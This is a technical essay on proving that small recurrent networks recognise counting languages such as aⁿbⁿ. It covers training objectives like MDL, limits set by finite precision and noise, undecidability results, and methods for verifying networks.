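Even for aⁿbⁿ, MDL selected a slightly different network. It encodes the data in 1,529.4 bits instead of 1,531.8, exactly the length that results from changing the probability of another a during the a's from 7/10 to 5/7. Another a followed 72% of the time in this training sample, slightly above the true probability of 70%. The counter can stay the same, and the network then accepts the same strings, but Theorem 4.1 is false for it.

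The published totals also indicate that the evolved counter is a ReLU unit rather than the other candidate discussed earlier, a linear unit with an extra link from #. For the starting network, the absolute values of the weights add up to 7 and their squares to 15. The reconstruction with a ReLU unit has links with weights 2, 1, 1 and −3, which give exactly these sums. An extra link with weight 1 would raise them to 8 and 16.

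In the second experiment, the objectives differed much less on the counting languages. For aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, all four ended within 0.2% of the optimum. This doesn't show that the counters stayed exact, because the test weights strings by their probability, so a failure at n = 100 would not show in the score. The differences remained large on Dyck-2, with L2 at 11.2% and MDL at 0.0%, and on English, with L2 at 39.3% and MDL at 0.8%.

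### What gradient descent did to correct networks

The third experiment ran gradient descent starting from networks that were already correct for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. These networks were built from activation functions that gradient descent can handle. The experiment left out MDL, which has no gradient.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
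| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every test loss went up, and Abudy and colleagues conclude that the standard objectives push networks away from correct solutions. For aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the results also fit a more harmless explanation, in which the counter stayed intact and the network merely adopted the sample's 72% as the probability of another a. Such a network would encode the training data in 1,529.2 bits and have a test loss 0.2% above the optimum. The trained network took 1,529.5 bits, and its test loss was also 0.2% above the optimum. MDL led to the same adjustment to the sample in the genetic search, but a slightly smaller one.

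With L1, the fit to the training data also got worse for all three languages. Overfitting would have improved the fit, so the penalty was probably pulling the weights away. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength (1) and one random seed.

The paper doesn't report the penalty strength for the genetic search. If it was also 1, the L1 penalty on the starting aⁿbⁿ network was 7, compared with the 1,532 bits needed to encode the data. That is almost no penalty, so the L1 and L2 results from the first two experiments would mostly show the effect of data fit alone. However, the final L1 network for aⁿbⁿ does illustrate the weakness of measuring weight size. Its absolute weights add up to 5.5, less than the correct network's 7, but its description is 460 bits long, compared with 139 for the correct network.

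### Is the objective or the optimiser at fault?

Lan, Abudy and their colleagues argue that the failures come from the objective, and that a better optimiser would only find the wrong network more reliably. The argument is convincing for plain cross-entropy on a small sample. A good optimiser finds the 126-unit network, and El-Naggar and colleagues showed separately that exact counters don't minimise the usual losses for their ReLU networks.

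The case against L1 and L2 is weaker, since the penalties were far too strong in one study and perhaps far too weak in the other. Neither study tuned the penalty strength to make the penalty similar in size to the loss on the data. MDL does this automatically because it measures both in bits.

With MDL, too, both the search and the objective can fail. When Lan and colleagues trained on 100 strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the search returned a network with 96.5% accuracy. It had missed a better option, since the correct network from the larger training set would have had a better MDL score on those 100 strings. With 500 strings, the objective favored the wrong network. Choosing among the three runs by training score instead of test score gave a network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 97.6% accuracy, although another run had produced one with 100%. Lan and colleagues explain that an unlucky sample can mislead MDL too.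 A network that only repeats the last letter would score 99.8% on that test.

Starting the search from a correct network can test the objective, but it can't show that a search from random networks would reach that network. If the search leaves the correct network, some other network scores better on the objective. If it stays, it may only have failed to find a better one.

Description length is hard to minimize in practice because it is not differentiable. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, for networks with at most a few dozen units, while their gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. They suggest looking for a differentiable substitute that still favors simple numbers.

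Which network has the shortest description also depends on how networks are encoded. The fraction 1/3 is simple but has no exact binary form, so if description length were measured in binary digits, the counters of the aⁿbⁿcⁿ network would be infinitely complex. For Dyck-2, the list of building blocks included the remainder after division by 3, without which the stack would have needed a longer description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description lengths for transformers that depend less on such choices, because asymptotically they compress as well as any other computable measure, up to an additive constant. That constant is negligible for long data sets, but when a network takes only 139 bits to describe, it could easily change which network has the shortest description.

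### What simplicity can guarantee

Short descriptions help because at most 2ᵏ rules have a description of k bits, so few of them can fit a large sample by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the standard result that if the true rule has a k-bit description, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data needs on the order of k/ε examples to reduce its error rate to ε.

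For a rule of 139 bits, an error rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence, the usual calculation requires about 100,000 training strings. But the guarantee covers only strings drawn from the same source as the training data. In the grammar used here, 0.08% of strings have n above 20, so a rule that is wrong only on those strings still meets the guarantee. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that even for ordinary test data, the connection between a neural network's description length and its generalization remains understudied.

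A guarantee for all lengths needs a different set-up. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) give the learner every string up to some length N, correctly labelled as legal or illegal. The learner tries descriptions from the simplest upwards and returns the first one that labels every string correctly. They call this learner the minimum-complexity interpolator. Unlike the MDL score of Lan and colleagues, it doesn't trade accuracy for brevity.

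Suppose the true language has a description of complexity c or less. N must then be large enough that any two different languages of complexity c or less disagree on some string of length N or less. The training data then rule out every wrong candidate that is as simple as the true language or simpler, so the learner's answer is correct at every length. If N is smaller, at least two of these languages have identical training data, so no learner, whatever its method, can be correct about both.

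For finite automata with c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough. To prove this, we take two such automata together, which gives 2c states, and sort the states into an accepting group and a rejecting group. We then keep splitting groups whenever one more symbol distinguishes two states in the same group, and stop after a round that splits nothing. There are 2 groups at the start and at most 2c at the end, so at most 2c − 2 rounds split a group. If the two starting states are ever separated, a string of at most 2c − 2 symbols separates them. For automata with 50 states, strings of up to 98 symbols are enough.

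Context-free grammars can generate aⁿbⁿ, which finite automata can't recognise, but no such formula exists for them. If a computer could calculate N from c, it could decide whether two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on all strings up to length N. That problem is undecidable, even for grammars like S → aSb, S → ab, where the right side of each rule has at most one symbol that can be rewritten. Chen and colleagues show that a computable N exists exactly when a computer can decide whether two descriptions define the same language.

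For every c there is some finite N, so the learner eventually reaches the right grammar for aⁿbⁿ, but no algorithm can determine from c alone when it has. The class of all context-free grammars is also much broader than a counting language requires. Equivalence has been known since the 1970s to be decidable for deterministic machines with a single counter, so a computable N exists for them.

The weights of the evolved aⁿbⁿ network show how fast N can grow. Changing its +2 weight to 2 − 1/m adds about 4 log₂ m bits to the description and causes the first mistake at n = m. A network with k extra bits can therefore match aⁿbⁿ until n is about 2 to the power k/4. With 38 extra bits that is n = 1,000, and with 80 it is about a million. The shortest-description learner does not choose these longer networks, which is correct if the true language is aⁿbⁿ. If the true language were one of the more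 complicated ones, the learner would wrongly choose aⁿbⁿ until it saw a string that reached the first difference.

The learner is also impractical. Even finding the smallest finite automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard. Lan and colleagues' networks were trained on a few hundred legal strings, rather than on every string up to some length.

### Counting programs and compressed strings

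*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) sharpens these bounds for transformers using C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. It proves that no computable N exists for C-RASP as a whole. For a restricted version, C-RASP₊, which can express exactly what fixed-precision transformers can, N grows exponentially with the size of the program.

The number of strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them are unnecessary. The strings that distinguish two programs can be highly repetitive. For example, a million a's followed by a million b's can be written in a few symbols as "a, 1,000,000 times; b, 1,000,000 times". Written this way, the strings needed have only polynomial length, both for C-RASP₊ and for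 programs that count without nesting one count inside another. This reduces the sample size from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

The size of the program predicts which counting tasks are hard to learn. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k bits, and the sample size needed grows polynomially with k. The known program for checking whether the number of a's is even, in strings with at most k of them, grows with k itself, and the bound on the sample size is exponential in k. In experiments, transformers generalized much better on the first task than on the second.

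Neither of these results covers aⁿbⁿ. The language isn't regular, so C-RASP₊ can't express it. A program without nested counts can't express it either, because its output depends only on how often each letter occurs and which letter comes last, and these are the same for aabb and abab. Full C-RASP can express aⁿbⁿ by requiring equal counts of a and b and no b before an a, but it has no computable bound. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether some natural class between fixed-precision transformers and C-RASP has a usable bound.

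## Finite precision and noise

The proofs for the counting languages assume that a unit can hold any whole number exactly. Computers store each unit's value in a fixed number of bits, usually 16, 32 or 64, and with that limit no recurrent network accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n.

### Why a fixed number of bits is never enough

If everything a network carries from one symbol to the next fits in B bits, the network has at most 2ᴮ states. The runs a, aa, aaa, ..., up to 2ᴮ + 1 a's, outnumber these states, so two of them, aⁱ and aʲ with i < j, leave the network in the same state. The network then processes any continuation identically after either run.

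If the network accepts aⁱbⁱ, it gives each of the i b's and the final # a probability of at least ε. It must give them the same probabilities after aʲ, because aⁱ and aʲ leave it in the same state. If it also accepts aʲbʲ, it gives every a in aʲ a probability of at least ε. So a network that accepts both legal strings also accepts aʲbⁱ, which has too few b's. A network with a yes/no output gives the same answer for aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ because both strings leave it in the same state.

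This argument doesn't depend on the architecture, the weights or the training. It also shows that a network that is right for every n up to N must reach N different states, which takes at least log₂ N bits of memory.

Some networks have finitely many states even without rounding. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, proves this for simple recurrent networks with whole-number weights and units clipped to the range from 0 to 1. After the first step every unit is exactly 0 or 1, so d units have at most 2ᵈ states. The evolved aⁿbⁿ counter also has whole-number weights, but its count has no upper limit.

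### What each kind of counter costs

An additive counter uses close to the minimum of log₂ n bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision and can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a value halfway between two representable numbers, which the standard rule rounds back to 16,777,216. The counter then stays at that value however many a's follow. A network with this counter therefore wrongly accepts 20 million a's followed by 16,777,216 b's, and wrongly rejects 20 million a's followed by 20 million b's.

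The evolved network for aⁿbⁿ can get stuck one step earlier, because it adds 2 to its count for each a and subtracts 1 at every step. If the computer adds the 2 first, a count of 16,777,215 becomes 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 1 then gives 16,777,215 again.

The oscillating networks use up precision much faster. If each a multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.7, it uses log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51, bits of precision. Floating-point's finer resolution near zero doesn't help, because the unit stores the fixed point plus the distance. If the fixed point is 0.6, for example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.6 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and the distance is smaller than that after 47 a's. Each b then enlarges the rounding errors along with the distance.

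| Number format | Bits of precision | Additive counter exact up to | Contracting counter lasts for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 15 a's |
| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 2,048 | 21 a's |
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 16,777,216 | 46 a's |
| 64-bit floating point | 53 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 103 a's |

Each additional bit of precision doubles the range of the additive counter but extends the range of the contracting counter by only about two a's. The network that Wiles and Elman adjusted by hand to reach n = 85 would need about 44 bits at a contraction factor of 0.7. It must therefore have used more than 32-bit precision or had a contraction factor of at least 0.82.

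The size of the numbers can matter too. If a program computes the evolved network's constant σ(−15) in 16-bit floating point as 1/(1 + e¹⁵), the exponential exceeds the largest number in that format and the result is 0. Without this constant, the network accepts abb, as explained earlier.

### Where the hand-built LSTM fails

Lan and colleagues' claim that their hand-built LSTM is correct for any n holds only if its gates are exactly 1. In exact arithmetic the forget gate is σ(127) = 1 − δ, with δ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so by the drift formula the memory holds about 1 − n²δ just before the last b.

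The published output weights determine how far it can fall before the predictions go wrong. If d is the value in memory during the b's, then

$$\ln\frac{P(b)}{P(\#)} = 9.70\left(\frac{2\tanh(d)}{\tanh(1)} - 1\right).$$

The network strongly favours b when d = 1 and favours # just as strongly when d = 0. With a per-step threshold of 0.01, it fails in stages.

| n | Memory before the last b | Effect |
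|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.63 | P(#) reaches 0.01, so the network also accepts the string with one b missing |
| 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.40 | # becomes more probable than b |
| 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.20 | P(b) falls below 0.01, so the network rejects aⁿbⁿ |

At a billion symbols per second, reading a string with n = 2.9 × 10²⁷ would take almost 200 billion years, so the failure has no practical importance. It does contradict the claim that the network works for "any n".

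On a real computer, where the gate rounds to 1, the network fails much sooner and for a different reason. In 32-bit arithmetic the counter gets stuck at 2²⁴, so the first legal string the network rejects has n = 16,777,217. In 64-bit arithmetic the first rejection comes just above n = 9 × 10¹⁵.

Increasing the precision helps only up to a point. With 180 bits, the gate σ(127) still rounds to 1 and the counter is exact up to about 10⁵⁴. With 190 bits, σ(127) no longer rounds to 1, so the leak returns and the network fails near 10²⁷. To be correct at every length, the network would need both rounded gates and an exact counter.

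### Treating the gates as saturated

Researchers often make this combination explicit by studying a saturated network in place of the real one. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, define it by multiplying all the weights θ by a number N and letting N grow without limit:

$$f_{\text{sat}}(x;\theta) = \lim_{N\to\infty} f(x; N\theta).$$

In the hand-built LSTM, the forget and input gates become exactly 1, each output gate becomes 0 or 1, and the proposals become −1, 0 or 1. The memory then holds the exact count, and induction gives a trace table for every n, as it did for the evolved network.

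The limit must leave out the output layer. Multiplying the output weights by a large N would push the probabilities during the a's from 0.7 and 0.3 towards 1 and 0, so the network would reject every string at its first b.

The order of the two steps also matters. The definition fixes a string first and then lets the weights grow, so each string can have its own sufficiently large weights. No finite N works for all strings at once. If G is the input to the forget gate, the LSTM predicts the last b correctly up to length n only if

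$$G > 2\ln n + 0.5.$$

For the longest string in Lan and colleagues' test (n = 1,500), a gate input of 15.2 would have been enough. The required input grows so slowly with n that the saturated network is a good approximation of an LSTM with large weights, but a poor one of a trained LSTM whose gate input is 7 or 8.

Saturation also removes other ways of counting. In a simple network, each sigmoid unit would output only 0 or 1, so an oscillating network that had learned to count to 25 would keep only a few states. The evolved aⁿbⁿ counter has no gates to saturate, and scaling its recurrent weight of 1 would stop it from counting correctly.

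### When every step adds a random error

Rounding errors are the same each time the network reads a given string. In an analog circuit or a brain, the errors vary from run to run. Suppose each symbol adds an independent random error to an additive counter, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of symbols. After aⁿbⁿ it is

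$$s\sqrt{2n}.$$

With s = 0.001, this reaches half a step at n = 125,000. If every symbol instead added an error of exactly 0.001 in the same direction, the total would reach half a step at n = 250.

If the errors are normally distributed, no output rule can extend the range indefinitely. The counter's values spread around 0 after aⁿbⁿ and around 1 after the same string with one b missing. As n grows, the two distributions overlap more. With s = 0.001, beyond about n = 275,000, they overlap so much that no rule can identify both strings with 75% reliability.

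In an oscillating network, each b multiplies the earlier errors by 1/0.7. In the simplified model used earlier, the final value should be 1 and the cutoff is 1/2, which leaves a margin of 1/2. With s = 0.001, the standard deviation of the final value reaches this margin at about n = 16.

### Theorems about noisy networks

In the 1990s, three groups of results established what noisy networks can recognise if their states stay bounded. This assumption holds for sigmoid and tanh networks and for GRUs, but not for an ideal additive counter.

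Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered noise that can move the state by at most a fixed distance, and required the output to be right every time. He concluded that such a network can do no more than a finite automaton. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a page in an online survey, each state of the automaton corresponds to a region of the network's state space, and the regions can't overlap.

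The published proof was faulty. Maass and Orponen (1997), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that it assumed a bounded region has room for only finitely many separate pieces. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. In a 1998 note, *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey agreed that the proof was incorrect but said the problem was in how he had stated an earlier theorem.

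With noise of a fixed size, a network can distinguish only finitely many counts of a's, so it can't recognize aⁿbⁿ at every length. Suppose the noise can move each of d units anywhere within a distance η, as long as the unit stays between −1 and 1. The states the network might be in after aⁱ fill a volume of at least ηᵈ. The sets of states for different i can't overlap, because a shared state would lead to the wrong answer for some continuation. The whole space has volume 2ᵈ, so the network can distinguish at most (2/η)ᵈ counts. For two units and η = 0.01, the limit is 40,000 counts.

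Maass and Orponen dropped the requirement of perfect reliability. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The state stays in a bounded region of d-dimensional space.
- The noise has a probability density that is uniformly continuous, or can be split into finitely many pieces that are. The same continuity bound has to hold whatever state the noise acts on.
- The network gives the right answer for every string with a probability of at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0.

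With such noise, the network recognises only regular languages, even if it can use almost any update rule, including a discontinuous one, and can keep computing after the string ends. Since aⁿbⁿ is not regular, even a tiny amount of this noise brings the reliability below 1/2 + ρ on some string.

The reason resembles the finite-state argument. After a run of a's, the network has a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. Under the assumptions, there can be only finitely many distributions that all differ from one another by more than a given amount. Some two runs of different lengths therefore produce almost the same distribution, and reading the same b's afterward can't increase the difference.

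This result depends on the region being bounded. If a network has an additive counter with no upper limit and rounds it to the nearest whole number at the start of every step, noise that moves the counter by less than 1/2 never causes an error. Such a network could accept aⁿbⁿ at every length.

Maass and Orponen also proved a partial converse. For every regular language, there is a recurrent network that recognises it without error as long as noise never moves any unit by more than some positive bound η. Errors don't have to accumulate in such a network, because each update can bring the state back well inside the right region. A claim about every length can therefore hold despite both rounding and small bounded noise if the language is regular.

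Gaussian noise is more damaging because it occasionally moves the state a long way. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag (1998) assumed a closed and bounded state space and noise whose density stays above a positive minimum over a wide range. The noise then carries the network from any state into a common set of states with at least some fixed probability c. Each symbol therefore multiplies the difference between two distributions over states by at most 1 − c, so information about the start of the string fades.

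If the required reliability is 1/2 + ρ, the network can't use anything before the last r symbols once

$$(1-c)^r < 2\rho.$$

With c = 0.01 and a reliability of 75%, r is 69. The network must then accept both a⁶⁹b⁶⁹ and a⁷⁰b⁶⁹ or reject both, because the last 69 symbols of each are all b's. In general, such a network can recognise a language only if, apart from finitely many strings, membership depends only on a fixed number of final symbols. For example, it can recognise the strings of 0s and 1s that end with 0, but not those that begin with 0.

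For small noise, this bound is far too weak to predict the length at which a network will fail. For example, if a single unit ranges between −1 and 1 and has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the noise must reach about 100 standard deviations to push the two extremes into the same states. This makes c tiny, and the bound on r exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰. The theorem rules out aⁿbⁿ in principle, but the estimates for the particular counters are much more informative about actual lengths.

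### Computers have finite memory too

A natural reply is that people prove programs correct for all inputs even though every computer is finite. A sorting program is still correct when a list is too long to fit in a laptop's memory, because the proof is about the program running on an ideal machine.

The comparison works well for the evolved aⁿbⁿ network. Its counter needs only 2, −1 and 1, which are the same in every format. Run with the same weights and integers of unlimited size, the network will count until the computer runs out of memory. The hand-built LSTM has no such guarantee, since higher precision eventually exposes the leak in its gates.

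Programs with fixed-size numbers have the same weakness as the network in 32-bit arithmetic. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. A common version finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by 2. Its usual proof assumes that whole numbers have no size limit, but the sum can exceed the largest 32-bit integer once the list has more than about a billion items. A proof about ideal numbers applies to the real program only if a second proof shows that every value stays within range.

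For the evolved network that second proof is short. Up to a count of 16,777,215, 32-bit arithmetic represents every value of the counter exactly, whichever part of the update the computer applies first. The output probabilities involve some rounding, but the total error stays below 5 × 10⁻⁷, within the margin of 10⁻⁶ in Theorem 4.1. With the usual rounding and a per-step threshold of 0.01, the theorem then becomes:

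In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the network accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 to 16,777,215 and rejects every other string that begins with at most 16,777,215 a's.

The second half still covers infinitely many strings, because the symbols after the first illegal one make no difference. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit on n is 9,007,199,254,740,991, and a computer reading a million symbols per second would take about 570 years to read the longest legal string.

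A guarantee up to a fixed length is weak on its own, because a large enough lookup table could also meet it. A finite automaton that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = 16,777,215 needs more than 33 million states. The evolved network reaches the same limit with a 139-bit description, and each extra bit of precision doubles that limit without any change to the weights.

Finite precision also doesn't explain why trained networks fail so early. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained fails just beyond n = 256, but an exact counter in 32-bit arithmetic would work up to an n more than 65,000 times as large.

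## Whether a computer can find or check the proof

To prove the evolved aⁿbⁿ network correct, someone had to read its seven units and work out a formula for the counter. No program can take the weights of an arbitrary recurrent network and report whether it accepts aⁿbⁿ, but one can do this for networks that provably work like a machine with a single counter.

### Why no program works for every network

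As mentioned earlier, recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, a device that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved this for networks with rational weights. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, outline the construction:

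- The tape splits at the machine's current position into two stacks. Moving along the tape pops a symbol from one stack and pushes a symbol onto the other.
- One unit stores each stack as a fraction in base 4, much like Korsky and Berwick's base-5 stack.
- Other units record which rule applies next.
- A halting unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 when it stops.

No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt, but an algorithm that could check any recurrent network for aⁿbⁿ would be able to. Given a Turing machine, we can add units to the evolved aⁿbⁿ network that simulate the machine, one step per symbol, whatever the symbol is, and connect the halting unit to the output for # with a weight of 15. The resulting network accepts aⁿbⁿ at every length exactly when the machine never halts.

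If the machine never halts, the link has no effect and the network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ. If the machine halts after T steps, the output for # then rises from σ(−15) to σ(0), which is 1/2. This gives # a probability of 0.13 after T a's, which is above the per-step threshold of 0.01, so the network accepts a string of T a's with no b's.

The machine could, for example, search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ if and only if the conjecture is true. A program that tests longer and longer strings would eventually find an error if there is one, and would otherwise run forever.

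The original construction uses units whose values are clipped to between 0 and 1, and it lets the network keep computing after the input ends. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) adapts the construction to networks that stop after the last symbol and have one layer of ReLU units, rational weights and a softmax output. Two ReLU units can replace each clipped unit, because max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) equals z clipped to between 0 and 1.

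No algorithm can decide whether two such networks assign the same probability to every string. The proof uses two networks whose only letter is a. One always gives a and the end symbol a probability of 1/2 each. The other simulates a machine and gives the same probabilities until the machine halts, when the probability of the end symbol rises to 0.73. The same pair shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given network has an equivalent with fewer hidden units. So even when a correct network is available, no general method can find the smallest network equivalent to it.

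Marzouk and de la Higuera replaced one of the two networks with a finite automaton with probabilities on its transitions. The problem remains undecidable even if the automaton has only one state. It becomes decidable if we compare the two only on strings up to length m, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of digits in m. A program can simply run the network when m is 1,000, but the comparison may take too long when m has 30 digits.

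They leave open whether the result holds for sigmoid and tanh units, and whether an algorithm can decide if a finite automaton accepts exactly the strings to which a network gives at least some fixed probability. For ReLU networks, an earlier proof by Chen and colleagues seems to imply that no algorithm can. Their proof builds a network that gives some string a probability of at least 0.25 if a given machine halts, and gives every string less than 0.12 if it doesn't. With a cutoff of 0.12, the network accepts no strings exactly when the machine never halts, so deciding whether it matches an automaton that rejects everything would solve the halting problem.

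Rounding makes all these problems decidable in principle, because a network with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states. But a network with 20 units of 32 bits each has up to 2⁶⁴⁰ states, far too many to check one by one.

### Networks that work like one-counter machines

These results rule out a method that works for all networks, but not methods that work for a narrower class. A deterministic one-counter machine has a finite number of control states and one counter that holds a non-negative whole number. Its next move depends only on the control state, the symbol it reads and whether the counter is 0. Each move changes the counter by at most 1.

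Valiant and Paterson proved in 1975 that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic one-counter automata accept the same language, but their method could take more than polynomial time. Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, proved that if two of these automata accept different languages, they disagree on some string whose length is at most polynomial in the number of control states. A computer can therefore settle the question in polynomial time. Two publications from the 1980s had already claimed a polynomial-time method, but Böhm and colleagues found those proofs too imprecise to verify.

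If two of these machines agree on every string up to the polynomial length, they agree on all strings, so a finite test can prove that they are equivalent. The paper doesn't calculate the polynomial because its authors preferred a proof without those details. Anyone who wanted to use the bound directly would have to work it out first.

To apply this to a network, we must first prove that the network is a one-counter machine. The unit rules given earlier make this easy for the network that Lan and colleagues evolved for aⁿbⁿ. The counter starts at 0 and always changes by a whole number. The three outputs depend only on the last symbol and on whether the counter is above 0. With a per-step threshold of 0.01, the network is therefore the following machine, which rejects any symbol not listed.

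| Last symbol | Counter | Accepted next symbols | Change to the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | a | +1 |
| a | above 0 | a or b | +1 for a, −1 for b |
| b | above 0 | b | −1 |
| b | 0 | # | none, the string ends |

The algorithm compares this with a reference machine for aⁿbⁿ, such as the three-state machine of Weiss and colleagues. It runs both on the same symbols and looks for a point where one accepts a symbol and the other doesn't. Both counters go up on each a and down on each b, so they always hold the same value. This means only the four situations in the table can occur. The machines agree in all four, which proves that the network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ.

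The comparison is also useful when a network is wrong, because it can return a shortest string on which the two machines disagree. Suppose acceptance depends only on the last prediction. The ReLU counter stays at 0 after a single b, so the network predicts # and accepts the string b, a counterexample that a program would find immediately.

The reduction also works for counters with other step sizes, as long as the recurrent weight is exactly 1. In the aⁿb²ⁿ network, each a adds 2 to the counter. We can store half the count, rounded down, in the machine's counter and the remainder in its control state. The flawed aⁿbⁿ counter with a weight of 1.999 goes up by 0.999 and down by 1. If we count in thousandths, it is a one-counter machine with a few thousand control states, and the comparison would find its first error, at n = 1,000. With a recurrent weight of 0.999, this reduction would fail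 because the stored value would need more digits at every step.

Such a comparison could find errors that random tests miss. With a threshold of 0.005, the evolved Dyck-1 network makes its first error on a string nested too deeply for random tests to reach. A machine with about 300 control states can reproduce the network's behaviour, and comparing it with a correct machine for Dyck-1 would return the shortest string that the network wrongly rejects, which is 299 opening brackets followed by 299 closing ones.

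The aⁿbⁿcⁿ network has two counters, and machines with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of them. Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic machines with one stack, which is enough for Dyck-2. But Böhm and colleagues reported in 2013 that the best known upper bound on the time required was still far from practical.

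The hand-built LSTM is a one-counter machine only if its gates are exactly 1. In exact arithmetic they are less than 1, so the memory cell loses part of its stored value at each step. The comparison would therefore apply to the saturated version, in which the gates are set to 1, and not to the network itself.

### What automatic methods establish

Most work on verifying or explaining recurrent networks doesn't start from a counter machine. The methods differ mainly in which strings their results cover.

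| Method | Result | Strings covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | Proof or counterexample | Up to a chosen length |
| Invariant inference | Proof, if the invariant is strong enough | All lengths, if the invariant holds at every step |
| Extraction | A candidate rule | Only those used to compare it with the network |
| Reduction to a one-counter machine | Proof or counterexample | All lengths |

Unrolling copies the network once for each symbol, which turns it into a network without a loop. A solver can then check properties of the copies, or a program can run them. For aⁿbⁿ with a per-step threshold, checking every legal prefix with up to N a's is enough to cover every n up to N. For N = 1,500, this takes about 1.1 million updates if the program saves the state after each a, but it doesn't show whether the network is correct for any larger n.

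If an invariant holds at the start and every update preserves it, it holds at every length. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) use a program to search for invariants, which reduces verifying a recurrent network to problems about networks without a loop. They report that their prototype performed orders of magnitude better than earlier tools.

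The evolved aⁿbⁿ counter is simple enough to show how such a search could work. Suppose the program assumes that, on legal prefixes, the counter has the form

$$c = \alpha n_a + \beta n_b + \gamma,$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of a's and b's read so far. The counter is 0 after the opening #, so γ = 0. Each a adds 1, so α = 1, and each b subtracts 1, so β = −1. A solver then only has to check that the outputs are right whenever the counter has this value.

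If the weight were 1.999 instead of 2, the program would find α = 0.999, and the solver would report the error at n = 1,000.

This search works because someone chose the right form for the invariant. "The counter never exceeds the number of symbols read" is also an invariant, but it doesn't determine when the network predicts #. With sigmoid or tanh units, the program can usually compute only upper and lower bounds on each value, and these may be too loose to separate a count of 0 from a count of 1.

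Extraction means looking for a simpler rule that behaves like the network. In the 1990s, researchers grouped a network's states into clusters and treated each cluster as a state of a finite automaton. Separately from their study of counting, Weiss and colleagues adapted L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is in the language, which they answered by running the network. The second is whether the current automaton is fully correct and, if not, which string it gets wrong. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, Weiss and colleagues could answer the second only approximately and suspected that an exact answer was intractable.

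This method can't finish on a perfect aⁿbⁿ network if the answers are exact. A finite automaton that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = N needs 2N + 1 states, not counting one for rejected strings. Each longer counterexample would lead to a larger automaton, and none would be right. A person or program might notice the pattern in these automata and propose a grammar or a counting program, but that would still be a guess about the network.

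A proof by extraction therefore has to show both that the network is equivalent to the candidate and that the candidate accepts the right language. If the candidate is a one-counter machine, an algorithm can do the second part. Errors can remain in the first part. For example, the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues fails only beyond n = 256, so a comparison on short strings could have matched it with a perfect counter.

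### Checking a finished proof

A computer can check a proof it couldn't have found. Once a person supplies the trace table for aⁿbⁿ, the computer only has to check that each legal symbol leads from one row to another and that the probabilities in every row meet the criterion. This also works for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, despite its two counters, because its invariants are linear equations and each letter changes both sides in a fixed way.

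The strictest check would use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. For aⁿbⁿ, most of the work would be arithmetic with fractions and one induction. The only awkward number is σ(−15), which is larger than every error in Theorem 4.1, so the proof needs only the fact that e¹⁵ is greater than a million.

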